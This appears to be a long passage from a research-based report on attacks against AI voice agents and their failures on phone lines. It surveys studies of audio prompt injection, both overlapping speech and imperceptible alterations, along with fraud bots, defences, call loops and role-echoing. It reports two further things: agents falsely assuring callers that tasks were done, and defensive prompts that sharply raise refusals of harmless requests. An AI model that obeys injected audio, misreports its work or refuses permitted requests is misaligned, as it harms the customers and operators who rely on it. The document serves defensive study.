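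He and colleagues also tested safety instructions, which cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6% when the attacker only lied, but attacks using prompt injection still succeeded 45.0% of the time. Stricter instructions can also make an agent less useful. In the survey's own comparison of ten audio models, a defensive prompt reduced the average success rate of attacks meant to draw out harmful answers from 24.5% to 6.4%, but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 17.1% to 46.1%. Some of those attacks altered the sound, so the figures don't apply directly to a caller who only talks.

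Audio models may be easier to mislead through speech than through text. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) measured how often misleading pressure swayed them when the same words were written and when they were spoken by a synthetic voice. On school mathematics problems, the score for GPT-4o mini rose from 2.2 with text to 14.4 with speech, and for Qwen2-Audio from 40.5 to 79.6. Both models are old, and the effect should matter less in a cascade, whose language model receives only text.

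The attacker's manner seems to matter little. In *Aegis*, the five characters changed average success rates by only a few percentage points, and using a male or female voice changed them by two points at most. Li and colleagues see a possible gender bias in the voice result, but differences that small could easily be chance.

### Keeping the agent busy

Resource abuse had the highest success rates in *Aegis*, and query-only access didn't solve it. The attacker wants the answer itself, such as a joke or help with homework. The agent can give that without a customer record, so restricting its database access doesn't prevent the abuse.

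The rates of 44.8 to 71.2% are less serious than they sound, because the judge counted an attack as successful if the agent properly engaged with even one unrelated question instead of steering the caller back to banking. The bank agent was also instructed never to refuse help and had no rule about off-topic questions. A company could add such a rule, but the test doesn't show how well it would work. Li and colleagues also describe more serious abuse, such as floods of password resets or fake delivery requests, but they measured only off-topic talk, not the minutes or money lost.

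In the card-service test, the agents cost between 1.6 and 20.8 cents per call, excluding phone charges, and typical calls lasted between one and two and a half minutes. That comes to about 1 to 11 cents a minute. If cost rises in proportion to call length, an hour of pointless conversation would cost the company roughly 65 cents to $7. A thousand such calls at once could cost up to $7,000 an hour, although callers using their own voice agents would have similar bills.

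Staff time is more expensive, and automated callers can sometimes reach it. On the utility line, Meyer and colleagues found that agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones to a person, though no task required it. The two groups had different tasks, so anger may not explain the gap. If hostile calls got through at a similar rate, several hundred out of 10,000 would reach employees. In *The agentic caller always rings at scale* (McConvey, 2026), Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection meant for this problem, warns that AI callers can use up support capacity while passing for legitimate customers. The warning doesn't include a count of such callers.

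To limit this kind of damage, code has to control the length and number of calls rather than access to records. Li and colleagues recommend detecting abuse and slowing down the callers responsible. The utility test ended any call after 15 minutes. A time limit also helps with accidental problems, such as two agents getting stuck in a loop. It helps too against manipulated audio like that in *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which makes a speech model keep producing output. Limits per phone number are weaker, because a caller can change numbers.

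### What fraudsters do on real phone lines

Security researchers already test deployed agents over real calls. *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, Zhang's poster at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference, presented a tool that phones voice agents, speaks attack scenarios to them and analyses the replies.

Most of the evidence about actual fraud comes from Pindrop, a company that sells voice authentication and deepfake detection to call centres. It sees many calls, but it also profits when companies worry about fraud. Its counts of particular incidents are more useful than its growth rates and forecasts.

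In one of the clearest incidents, a fraudster used one phone number to call a large regional bank's automated phone menu nine times over three days, according to Pindrop's *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025). The caller spent 137 minutes in the menu and tested more than 400 Social Security numbers, or about one every 20 seconds. The menu's responses made it easy to tell which numbers belonged to real accounts. A phone menu has no language model to persuade, so the failure was in ordinary code. Like the card-service agents, the menu gave a useful hint to a caller with no right to the account. An identity check therefore has to give the same response to every wrong answer and count failures across calls as well as within them.

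Bots appear to do the same thing on a larger scale. Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) reports that one large US healthcare provider has received more than 15,000 fraudulent bot calls since the summer of 2025, and that bots accounted for over half of all fraud there. The bots explored the phone menu, identified which requests triggered security checks and tested stolen personal data. Fraudsters then used this information on human staff, in some cases to reach health savings accounts. TransUnion, which also sells fraud prevention, describes similar bots that map phone menus and test account numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+* repeats the healthcare finding using Pindrop's data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

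It is less clear whether these callers were AI voice agents. Pindrop's researchers heard none of the usual traces of synthetic speech. They inferred that the callers were bots from commands that resembled programming, and background noise suggested an organised call centre. A simple script with no language model, working through a menu, could fit that description. Pindrop puts the provider's "account exposure" at over $40 million, which normally means the money in the accounts at risk, not the amount stolen.

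A cap on the size of each refund can't stop bots that make many small requests. In *Pindrop Takes on AI Voice Deepfakes* (Fisher, 2026), a Pindrop executive describes a retailer that found bots asking for $21 refunds across thousands of calls. Each refund was small enough for the retailer's agents to approve without further authorisation, so the retailer paid. Every thousand successful requests would cost it $21,000. Counting similar requests across all calls might catch the scheme. Pindrop's own report describes refund bots working through retail websites, so it is uncertain how much of the scheme happened by phone.

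Pindrop's headline figure, a 1,210% rise in AI fraud during 2025, is hard to interpret because the company gives no starting number. An earlier rise of more than 1,300% took deepfake attacks from one every two days to seven a day. Pindrop's forecasts deserve even more caution, since it expected call-centre fraud to grow by 4% in 2024 and then measured 26%. For 2025, it predicted that call-centre fraud would grow by 8% and that deepfake fraud could rise by 162%. *Deepfakes are overwhelming businesses unprepared to deal with AI threat* (McConvey, 2026) reports a newer Pindrop finding that 93% of business leaders fear they are unprepared, but this measures opinion rather than attacks.

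According to the 2025 report, Pindrop classed 1 in every 599 calls to its customers in 2024 as fraudulent, or 0.17%. In the last quarter of that year, synthetic voices made up 0.33% of calls. The two figures may not cover the same calls, but if they are comparable, about half of the synthetic voices must have belonged to callers who weren't committing fraud, even if every fraudster used one. Pindrop had already seen virtual assistants phone companies on behalf of customers, for example to close an account, and attackers pose as virtual legal assistants to make the same request.

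## Can hidden or overlapping sound make a voice agent obey a stranger?

The callers in those attacks said things that the agent was meant to hear. In audio prompt injection, the sound carries an instruction that the agent's user didn't give and may not have noticed. Researchers have tested two kinds. In one, a stranger's speech overlaps the user's. In the other, an attacker alters a recording so slightly that a listener shouldn't notice the change, but the model responds as if the recording contained a command.

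Attacks using hidden or overlapping sound often succeed in laboratory tests. Nobody seems to have published a test of either kind against a voice agent over a real phone line.

### Why a model may follow the wrong voice

A human receptionist who hears a second voice on the line usually realises that someone else is talking, but a voice agent has to work this out from the signal. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* that an agent can hear the words without knowing where the speech came from, whether the speaker was addressing it, or whether that speaker has the authority to instruct it.

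Models often fail to detect a change of speaker. In *Still Between Us?*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models that accept speech, including a version of GPT-4o, on recordings in which a third person interrupts the user. In one example, someone asks whether to order the new pasta and a companion says to get the usual. A model may treat both remarks as coming from one person who changed their mind.

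To find out what the models relied on, Lee and colleagues chose interruptions that would also make sense as one person's speech and re-created them in a single voice. The words were identical, so only the voices could show whether someone had interrupted. A model trained on ordinary examples of interruptions tended to react to the words and neglect the change of voice, even though it received the sound of both voices. Adding single-voice versions to its training reduced the problem.

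In a cascade, the language model may get no information about who said what, because a transcript doesn't include it unless separate software labels the speakers.

The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) notes that identifying or verifying a speaker doesn't establish what that person may authorise. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants that serve several people at once, includes cases in which one person requests an action that only another may approve. The assistant should act if the approver has approved exactly that action, refuse if they have rejected it, and ask them if they are undecided.

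Changes that a listener would miss exploit a different weakness. A model converts sound into numbers and computes its response from them. People and models rely on different features of a sound, so a change that a person would barely notice can still alter the numbers enough to change the response. The recording doesn't have to contain hidden words that a person could make out by listening harder.

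### Speech that overlaps the user's

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests of overlapping speech, the AudioAgentSecurity benchmark, on eleven agents. It has 2,160 attack recordings in eight scenarios, from smart-home control to managing money. In each recording, a user makes a harmless request while another voice gives a harmful instruction. The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. The agents' tools were simulated, and another model, Qwen-Max, helped judge whether each agent had followed the stranger, based on its responses and tool calls.

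On average, attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time across all eleven agents. They succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 69.1%, and least often against the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 27.0%. But Flash-Lite completed only 42% of users' requests even without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so many of the attacks on it may have failed because it couldn't carry out the harmful instructions. Liu and colleagues suspect that better hearing also makes the stronger models more sensitive to disguised speech.

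The attacks also disrupted the user's own request. On average, the agents completed 76% of requests without an attack and 25% during one, so a genuine user would often have had reason to suspect something was wrong, though perhaps only after the agent had acted.

These averages cover ten ways of disguising the stranger's speech, with success rates from 6 to 82%. Two used sound above the range of human hearing and averaged 76%. Five distorted the speech until it resembled noise and averaged 34%. The other three left the speech audible but hard for the user to follow, for example by using a foreign language, and averaged 57%.

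The phone network can't carry sound above the range of human hearing. Without those two methods, the average falls to 43% across all agents and 64% for Gemini 3 Pro. A person's handset might still pick up such sound and convert it into something the network can carry.

Liu and colleagues also played attacks through the air. From half a metre away, the attacks succeeded 69% of the time on average when the source was directly in front of the device, and 28% when it was at a right angle. In another test, 20 volunteers talked to a Doubao AI Smartphone while attacks played nearby. They rarely noticed the inaudible attacks, which succeeded about 60% of the time, but often noticed the noise-like ones. When the attack used foreign or dialect speech, they tended to notice a voice but not understand it. These tests are good evidence of a risk to a device in the same room as the attacker, but they don't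 show what would happen to an agent at the other end of a phone call.

### Alterations that a listener would miss

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second kind of attack with a system called AudioHijack. In the paper's scenario, a user gives an assistant a recording that an attacker has already altered, such as a meeting to transcribe or a song to identify. The attacker can't see or change the user's request, but must know the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers of open models publish both.

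The researchers attacked 13 open models and measured success in two ways. The stricter measure was whether the attacker's planned response appeared exactly in the model's output. The other was whether the model did what the attacker wanted. Three language models judged this for misbehaviour such as refusing a request or passing on a phishing link. For tool misuse, the model had to call the right tool in a valid form with the right details. Average success rates for the different kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79 to 96% on user requests that the researchers hadn't used to prepare the audio.

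Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three commercial agents through programming interfaces, which let one company's software send data to another's. Recordings prepared on open versions of the same models caused tool misuse in 58% of trials on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 65% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini. The Voxtral Mini recordings also worked in 41% of trials on Voxtral Small, a larger model in the same family. An attacker may therefore not need the exact model, but Chen and colleagues report that attacks still transfer poorly between model families. A company that uses a closed model with no open relative is probably less exposed to this method.

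The rates for commercial agents need some adjustment because the researchers tested them only with attacks that had already worked on their own copies, 50 for each kind of misbehaviour. Tool misuse had succeeded about 85% of the time on the local versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini. If the attacks that failed locally had also been tried on the commercial versions and failed, the rates would have been about 50% and 56%. Those rates are still high for actions such as downloading a file or emailing someone's calendar to a stranger.

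The "commercial agents" were models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral, with tools that Chen and colleagues had defined. The researchers didn't attack a finished product, such as a bank's phone agent, which might have had further checks. They told both companies about the weakness.

The evidence that people wouldn't notice the alterations is weaker than the evidence that models respond to them. Chen and colleagues measured how much the sound had changed and used standard estimates of speech quality, but they didn't test human listeners. CyberInsider's headline, *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, is slightly misleading because the recordings are audible and the alteration is meant to pass for ordinary room echo.

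### Would it work over the phone?

These experiments did not send the audio over a phone line. The G.711 codec's narrow frequency range could remove a small alteration, and some researchers have treated compression as a defence for similar reasons.

In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) showed that compression doesn't reliably stop these attacks. They altered recordings of ordinary banking requests so that a model acting as a bank's voice agent would give a response chosen by the attacker. They then compressed the recordings with Opus, a codec common in internet calling, and with others including AAC, which is more common for music. The table gives the attack success rates for 50 recordings per model.

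| Model | Uncompressed | Opus, 64 kbit/s | Opus, 16 kbit/s | AAC, 64–192 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 88% | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82% | 76% | 36% | 54–66% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 44% | 40% | 2% | 0% |

Moderate Opus compression barely reduced the attacks' success rate, but heavy compression stopped most attacks on two of the three models. The AAC results show that success depended on both the codec and the model. A more conventional alteration, prepared for compression in the same way, succeeded at most 26% of the time on Qwen2-Audio.

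None of these figures can be assumed to hold for G.711, which Roh and colleagues mention but didn't test. G.711 also uses 64 kbit/s, but for a much narrower range of frequencies than Opus can carry. The alterations were mostly in the lower frequencies, some of which a phone line keeps and some of which it removes, so it's hard to guess whether the attack would work better or worse over G.711.

In the bank scenario, an attack counted as a success if the chosen text appeared in the model's output, whether or not any money would have moved. If a model's output wrongly shows that a caller has passed the identity check, a verification gate should still block access to the account. The attacker also needed the model's weights, and audio prepared for one model didn't work on the other two.

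Researchers have sent altered audio over phone networks, but not to command a voice agent. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) used a cellular network to test recordings meant to defeat automatic transcription and voice identification, so that a speaker could avoid surveillance. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) attacked voice authentication over a telephone network, with success rates from about 2 to 37%, depending on the system and the strength of the alteration. These results show that some altered audio still works over a phone call, but making a recogniser fail is easier than making a model carry out a particular instruction.

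None of the tests of voice agents is reported to have sent hidden audio over a phone line. Zhang's DEF CON tool calls real agents, but it speaks its attacks in ordinary words. AudioHijack and the Roh experiments used digital files, and Liu and colleagues played sound in rooms. AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* reports that the AudioHijack team also injected audio into a live AI voice chat, but it gives no success rate and doesn't mention a phone line. An experiment to fill this gap would send audio prompt injections through a telephone codec and a live call to an agent with working tools, then count the actions the agent took.

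The danger on a phone call also depends on who the stranger is. If a bystander speaks while a customer is on the line, the customer may already have passed the identity check, so the check would not stop the bystander. This situation is the closest match to the overlapping-speech tests. It mostly applies to human callers, because software such as the clinic's agent has no microphone to pick up a bystander's voice.

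If the caller is the attacker, there may be no user to deceive. The caller controls all the sound and can just talk to the agent, as in the attacks of the previous section. Hidden instructions would help only if they worked when plain speech didn't, or if they got past a filter or a person checking the transcript. Getting past such checks might be easier with a speech-to-speech model than with a cascade, where the operator can check the transcript first.

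### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues built a defence against overlapping speech called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV). It splits the incoming sound into two tracks, one for the main speaker and one for anything else. If the second track is loud enough to matter, CADV compares the voices on the two tracks. If the voices seem to belong to different people, it transcribes the second track and checks for meaningful speech. It blocks the input only if all three checks point to an attack. The user doesn't have to provide a voice sample in advance.

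CADV reduced the average attack success rate across the ten methods from 49.4% to 13.9%. It also did better than two defences that add instructions to the prompt, though the researchers compared them on only one model. It was less effective against foreign speech, which still succeeded 29% of the time.

However, CADV can mistake harmless conversation for an attack. Liu and colleagues mixed 200 harmless instructions with each of six kinds of background sound. False alarms stayed at or below 1.5% at a station, in street traffic, on a bus and in a park. They rose to 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room where several people were talking. A patient calling from a busy waiting room might have similar trouble. If a company received 10,000 spoken instructions a day and 1,000 came from places like the meeting room, CADV would wrongly stop about 350 of those 1,000.

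CADV also becomes less reliable if the attacker uses a recording or a good clone of the user's voice. It has a more basic limit on a phone line, where a hostile caller may be the only person speaking, so it can protect a customer from a bystander but does little to protect a company from the customer. An alteration like AudioHijack's also doesn't add a second speaker for CADV to find.

### Detecting malicious audio

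*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the company Emvo that labels a single speaker's words as safe or malicious while a recogniser transcribes them. The classifier takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor, while voice agents often need two or three seconds to answer. In a test on 947 clips, it labelled 99.2% correctly, missing 7 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagging 1 of 647 safe ones.

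Those results would probably be worse on a phone line. Voice actors recorded the clips in English in a studio, and Ranjan and colleagues didn't test telephone compression or measure the effect of noise. There were few errors, but most involved conditions to be expected on a phone line that anyone can call. Four of the seven missed attacks had significant background noise, and the one false alarm involved a non-native accent and two people talking at once.

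False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. Almost a third of the test clips were malicious. If only 100 of every 100,000 caller utterances were malicious, then at the measured error rates the classifier would catch about 98 of them and wrongly flag about 154 harmless ones, so roughly three in five alarms would be false. The test produced only one false alarm, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be several times higher. Ranjan and colleagues recommend using the classifier as one layer among several, with human review of uncertain cases.

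Chen and colleagues tried other ways to detect AudioHijack. A warning in the prompt, with examples of attacks, lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its response against the user's request caught only 28% of attacks, with a 4% false alarm rate. The model had trouble recognising an attack that had already changed how it interpreted the request.

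The researchers had more success with a detector that monitors the model's attention, a measure of how strongly each part of the input affects the response. AudioHijack shifts attention towards the altered audio. The detector caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers adapted the attack to avoid detection, the detector caught only 69%, and the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. A company that rents a model through a programming interface usually can't see its attention values, so it would need the model's provider to run this check.

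### Asking before acting

The simplest defence is to ask the user to confirm important actions. In the local AudioHijack tests, Voxtral Mini often, but not always, asked for confirmation before sending an email, without being told to. An attack that combined reading the calendar with sending an email worked 59% of the time on that model, compared with 83% and 95% on the other two. Code that holds every email until the user approves it should do better.

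Liu and colleagues suggest that when CADV can't tell a bystander from an attacker, the agent should state the requested action and ask whether the user asked for it. A false alarm would then lead to an extra question instead of a blocked request, but each question makes the call longer.

Asking for confirmation works best when a genuine customer is on the line and can say no, but it doesn't help if the caller is the attacker, who will say yes. Even with a genuine customer, the agent hears the answer through the same channel as the attack, so it could take a stranger's "yes" or a murmured "ok" as approval. *MSI-Bench* therefore sets a stricter rule than asking whoever is on the line, because the agent must check with the person who has the authority. For the riskiest actions, the agent could seek approval outside the call, for example in the customer's banking app.

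The software also has to act on a refusal. *Voice Agents* treats stopping the agent's speech and cancelling an action it has prepared as separate decisions. If a customer interrupts to say no, an agent that only stops speaking would still make the transfer.

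## What goes wrong when two voice agents talk to each other?

Two voice agents can waste a call, or get its result wrong, even without an attacker. Forwarding settings can send a call in a circle. Two agents can keep talking after they have nothing left to settle. A call can also end politely with the calling agent wrongly believing that the other agent has done what it asked. Telephone engineers have tools against circular forwarding, but those tools work on the messages that set up a call and don't take into account what the agents say once it connects.

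### Calls forwarded in a circle

Circular forwarding has already happened in a commercial product. MSP Process' *Preventing Infinite Call Forwarding Loops with AI VoiceAssist* explains that some customers of AI VoiceAssist, an automated answering service, entered a forwarding number that led back to the service, so it kept receiving and re-routing the same call. The vendor suggests forwarding to a number that can finish the call, such as a voicemail box, a queue or an employee's line, or setting up an agent that takes a message and never forwards calls.

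MSP Process doesn't report how many customers had the problem or how long the loops ran. In these cases, the loops connected the product to itself, not to another company's agent. A loop could also form between companies. Suppose the clinic forwards its after-hours calls to an answering service, and the service's agent forwards urgent ones to the clinic's main number. Each setting makes sense on its own, and neither company can inspect the other's.

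SIP, the protocol that sets up most internet calls, has a hop limit that stops calls from looping forever. Kolmisoft's *343 Too many hops* quotes the rule from the SIP standard. The calling software sets the Max-Forwards field in the INVITE, normally to 70, and each server that forwards the INVITE lowers the number by one. If it reaches zero before the call arrives, the network rejects the call with the error "Too Many Hops". A call looping between two servers would therefore go around at most 35 times.

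A server can sometimes catch a circle sooner by recognising an INVITE it has already handled. It can't reject every returning INVITE, though, because some return for good reasons. In Rosenberg's example, someone calls Joe, and Joe's computer forwards the call to Bob at the same company. The INVITE passes through the company's server twice, but the second time it has a different destination. Under the standard, this is a spiral and is allowed. A returning INVITE is a loop, and an error, only if its destination and routing details are unchanged, so that the server would make the same decision again.

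Some equipment defeats both protections by ending the incoming call and starting a new one on the far side, as providers often do at the boundary between their networks. The new INVITE may carry no trace of the old route, and its hop count may start again at 70. Kaplan and Pascual (2014), in *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)*, report that such endless loops had occurred "numerous times", usually because of a configuration mistake, and had caused service outages.

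Equipment makers had tried other ways of spotting loops, such as counting the open calls between the same two numbers. Kaplan and Pascual found these methods brittle, because it's hard to define how many is too many. Their standard instead requires the equipment to copy the old hop count into the new INVITE and lower it by one. It also lets manufacturers offer a setting that overrides the rule, since some operators reset the count to hide their network layout.

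A loop is worse if a server forwards each call to several destinations at once. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies*, by Sparks, describes how a few legitimate requests could then set off massive traffic between servers. It makes loop detection stricter for such servers and limits how many branches one request can have.

A voice agent that answers a call and then transfers it can reset the hop count in the same way. The original INVITE is complete once the agent answers, and the transfer may begin with a new one. Unless the agent's software copies the old count into the new INVITE, the network will normally treat the two as unrelated. This could explain how the AI VoiceAssist loops got past the hop limit, although MSP Process doesn't discuss it.

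The hop limit cannot stop a loop that exists only in the conversation. If the clinic's agent and the insurer's agent spend an hour thanking each other, the INVITE is delivered only once, at the start of the call, and the audio that follows has no hop count. On the network, it looks like any other hour-long call. Two agents that each return missed calls could also keep phoning each other for days, and each new call would start with a hop limit of 70.

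### Conversations that neither agent ends

Nobody seems to have published a documented case of two voice agents stuck in an endless conversation on a real phone line. The nearest evidence comes from software and from agents that write to each other.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit. The scanner flagged 74 possible loops, and the failures affected 47 projects, less than 1% of those scanned. One was an NVIDIA virtual assistant whose code could call the language model and its tools without limit. Another project kept asking the model for a plan until the reply was in a form the program could read. The scan examined code rather than recorded calls, so the count doesn't measure how often these faults occur in use.

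A voice agent could make the second mistake with a member number by asking for it again until it matches a record. If each attempt failed 18% of the time, as in the earlier ten-character example, and the attempts were independent, only about one call in 5,000 would need more than five. But a synthetic voice may repeat the number almost identically, and the recogniser may then make the same error each time. A person would probably slow down or say "S for sugar", but two machines might need a rule for changing method.

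*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of agents losing track of their roles in conversation. Researchers at Salesforce paired a customer's agent with a seller's agent to book a hotel room, buy a car or order industrial supplies. The agents exchanged written messages, not speech. Each had private instructions, its own tools and a command for ending the conversation. The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations across 66 combinations of models, pairing 22 customer set-ups with three seller set-ups.

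"Echoing" means that an agent abandons its role and takes on its partner's. In one supply-chain conversation, the buyer's agent, running on OpenAI's o3, wrote a formal offer to sell 100,000 battery cells for $320,000. In a car sale, the seller's agent asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The buyer's agent then offered to include the camera and lower the price to $35,000, as if it worked for the dealer. The buyer got a better deal, but only because the seller's agent didn't notice the reversal and accepted.

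Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% across models. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed most often, at 64 to 73% depending on the task, while GPT-5 stayed between 2 and 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% when ordering supplies to 58% when buying a car. Reasoning models echoed only slightly less often than the others, in 32.8% of conversations on average compared with 37.7%, and raising the reasoning effort from low to high made no difference. All these models are at least a year old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

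The customer's agent slipped more often. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect this is because developers mostly train models to serve customers and rarely train them to act as customers. If they are right, the clinic's agent is at more risk than the insurer's. A fourth setting, in which a doctor's agent talked to a patient's agent, offers some reassurance about medical calls. Most models didn't echo at all, although Llama 3.1 8B did 30% of the time. One patient's agent began interpreting the patient's blood-sugar readings itself.

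Echoing started after an average of 7.6 turns. The clinic's call, with ten questions and ten answers, would be long enough for that to happen. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, but when they did, they started earlier, at around the third or fourth turn.

An agent that loses track of its role could keep a call going. The customer normally ends a service call by saying they need nothing else. In one of the hotel conversations, the hotel's agent confirmed the booking, and the customer's agent then confirmed it back, welcomed the hotel's agent to the hotel and asked whether it could help with anything else. If both agents are waiting for a customer to say goodbye, the call may not end.

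But *Echoing* doesn't show that this happens for long. The researchers stopped each conversation after 12 turns per agent, and those with echoing averaged 9.6 turns, compared with 8.7 for the rest. They looked for echoing only in the 93.2% of conversations that ended in a completed transaction. An endless loop would most likely be in the other 6.8%, which would include any conversation that reached the limit without a deal.

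The model GPT-4o was used to label which conversations contained echoing. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150. Three other models flagged more conversations than GPT-4o, and the human reviewers flagged slightly fewer, so the true rates could be somewhat higher or lower.

### Keeping each agent in its role

Telling the agents to stick to their roles didn't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in about two-thirds of conversations even when explicitly instructed to represent only the customer. Adding reminders of the agent's role to the conversation history every few turns made things worse, because the agents started including the reminders in their messages.

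Structured replies worked better. Each agent had to fill in two fields, one for its role and one for its message, and the software passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to 9% among the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The Gemini models are excluded because they couldn't combine this format with tools, so the result isn't comparable with the 70% figure, which came from Gemini. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were already at or near 9% without the structure, so most of the improvement must have come from other models.

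The method should work on phone calls with a cascade, where the software could keep the role field and send only the message to the speech synthesiser. It's less clear how to do this with a speech-to-speech model. Nobody appears to have tested structured replies on a call.

The opposite risk is that an agent hangs up too early. In *test suites ai caller ends early in middle of voice call*, a post on the support forum of Vapi, which sells tools for building voice agents, a customer complained that test calls between two AI voices were ending halfway through, with the simulated caller saying goodbye. This is an anecdote with no confirmed cause, but it's a useful warning against making agents too quick to hang up.

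### What an unended call costs

Current prices give a rough idea of the cost. Suppose the clinic and the insurer both run their agents on Vapi and use Twilio, a phone-service company, for their lines. Vapi's *Pricing* lists 5 cents a minute for hosting, about 1 cent for speech recognition, 0.8 to 4.5 cents for the language model and 1.5 to 2.4 cents for the voice, which comes to 8.2 to 12.9 cents a minute for each agent. Twilio (2026) charges 1.4 cents a minute to place a US call and 2.2 cents to receive one on a toll-free number.

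The clinic would therefore pay 9.6 to 14.3 cents a minute and the insurer 10.4 to 15.1 cents, for a total of 20 to 29 cents a minute, or $12 to $18 an hour. Without a time limit, a conversation that began at 6 p.m. on Friday and went unnoticed until 9 a.m. on Monday would run for 63 hours.

| What ends the call | Length | Cost to both companies |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice on Monday | 63 hours | $754–1,111 |
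| Twilio's extended limit | 24 hours | $287–423 |
| Twilio's default limit | 4 hours | $48–71 |
| Vapi's default limit | 10 minutes | $2.00–2.94 |

The 63-hour call would be possible only if neither company's suppliers limited call length, since a limit on either side ends the call for both. Twilio and Vapi both set limits. Twilio's *limitations and edge cases* states that calls end after four hours, and its *Programmable Voice* (2021) adds that customers can extend the limit to 24 hours or set their own for each call. According to Vapi's *Call timeout settings*, an agent hangs up after ten minutes unless its operator chooses another limit, which can be as long as 12 hours.

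Another supplier, Retell AI, advertises 7 to 31 cents a minute for an agent in *Full Transparency*. At those rates, two agents talking for four hours would together cost $34 to $149. The list still includes some old models, so current prices may differ.

Long calls could also cost more per minute than short ones. Meyer and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google charge for the whole session so far each time their speech-to-speech models reply. If every turn adds the same amount of sound, this charge is ten times as high for the tenth reply as for the first, and the total for n replies is n(n + 1)/2 times the charge for the first. Doubling the length of a call would then roughly quadruple this part of the bill. Discounts for repeated input and limits on how much a model can process would reduce the effect, but a flat price per minute could still be too low to cover a call that lasts all night.

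A single stuck call costs little compared with the employee time needed to investigate it. The bigger risk is a mistake that affects many calls. If the same loop caught 1,000 of the clinic vendor's calls, they could cost a total of $48,000 to $71,000 under the four-hour limit, but less than $3,000 under the ten-minute limit. Stuck calls also take up lines. Vapi's basic plan allows four calls at once, so four loops would leave a small clinic with no agent available for its patients.

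### Limits on time and turns

Many voice agents hang up after a period of silence, but this doesn't stop two agents that keep talking without making progress, because each agent's speech restarts the other's timer. If one agent asks "Are you still there?" whenever the line goes quiet, the silence may never last long enough to end the call. Dapta's *Configure Call* gives this problem as a reason for a separate limit on total call length, which customers can set between one minute and two hours.

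Operators can't assume that a short limit on call length is in place. Speechify's *API* describes a setting that caps a call's length to control costs and "runaway calls". The setting is off by default, so only the longer limit in the customer's plan applies. The phrase "runaway calls" suggests that the company expects them, but it isn't evidence that one has happened.

A strict time limit would also cut off calls that were going well. The clinic's agent might wait half an hour for one of the insurer's employees, and a ten-minute limit would end the call before anyone answered. A limit on turns avoids this because waiting on hold doesn't use any, but it would have to be high enough for a genuine call with many questions. The clinic could use both, with a generous limit on time and a tighter one on turns.

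Hanging up doesn't finish the task, and software that redials may get stuck in the same loop. The operator also needs to limit the number of attempts and have a person take over once the limit is reached. The agent has to record the task as unfinished, or a call that a timer ended in the middle of a loop can be reported as a success.

### Calls that only seem to succeed

False success is the best measured of these failures. Meyer and colleagues' test on a utility company's billing line, called VAmoS Energy, used voice agents both to place the calls and to answer them. The caller, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, made two to four requests per call, such as paying a bill and then switching to paperless billing. In September 2026, the researchers ran 100 such tasks three times on each of 14 systems, or 4,200 calls in total. The conversations were spoken and took place on a simulation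 platform, with no real customers.

The systems completed 29.1% of the calls overall, with individual systems ranging from 17.3% to 44.7%. Grok Voice had the highest rate, followed by Gemini 3.8 Live at 40.1% and GPT-Live at 39.2%, though the differences among these three could be due to chance. A call counted as complete only if the agent protected the account, made exactly the right changes to it and told the caller everything the task required.

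The caller considered its goal met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those calls (54.2%) had failed. The caller could hear an assurance such as "your payment is recorded", but it couldn't see whether the agent had recorded the payment or entered the right amount. Some agents forgot a change the caller had already confirmed, because the caller had moved on to the next request. Others left out a figure or gave the wrong rule.

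In three tasks, no system ever succeeded. The customer had missed an instalment on a payment plan, but most agents checked a tool that showed only overdue bills, and it returned zero. They repeated the zero without looking up the plan, and the caller had no way to know that a second record existed.

The 54.2% comes from tasks chosen for their difficulty, so it shouldn't be read as a rate for ordinary calls. Meyer and colleagues picked the 100 tasks from about 2,000 possible combinations, and harder tasks leave more failures to overlook. If all 1,122 calls belong to the set the researchers counted, the caller was satisfied after roughly two in five failed calls. With 1,000 simpler calls, if agents completed 900 and the caller still missed two in five of the 100 failures, then 40 of the 940 calls that seemed successful, or about 4%, would have failed.

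Most of the errors the researchers found in their automated grading were successful calls marked as failures. They removed the ones they confirmed, but any that remain would make the 54.2% figure slightly too high.

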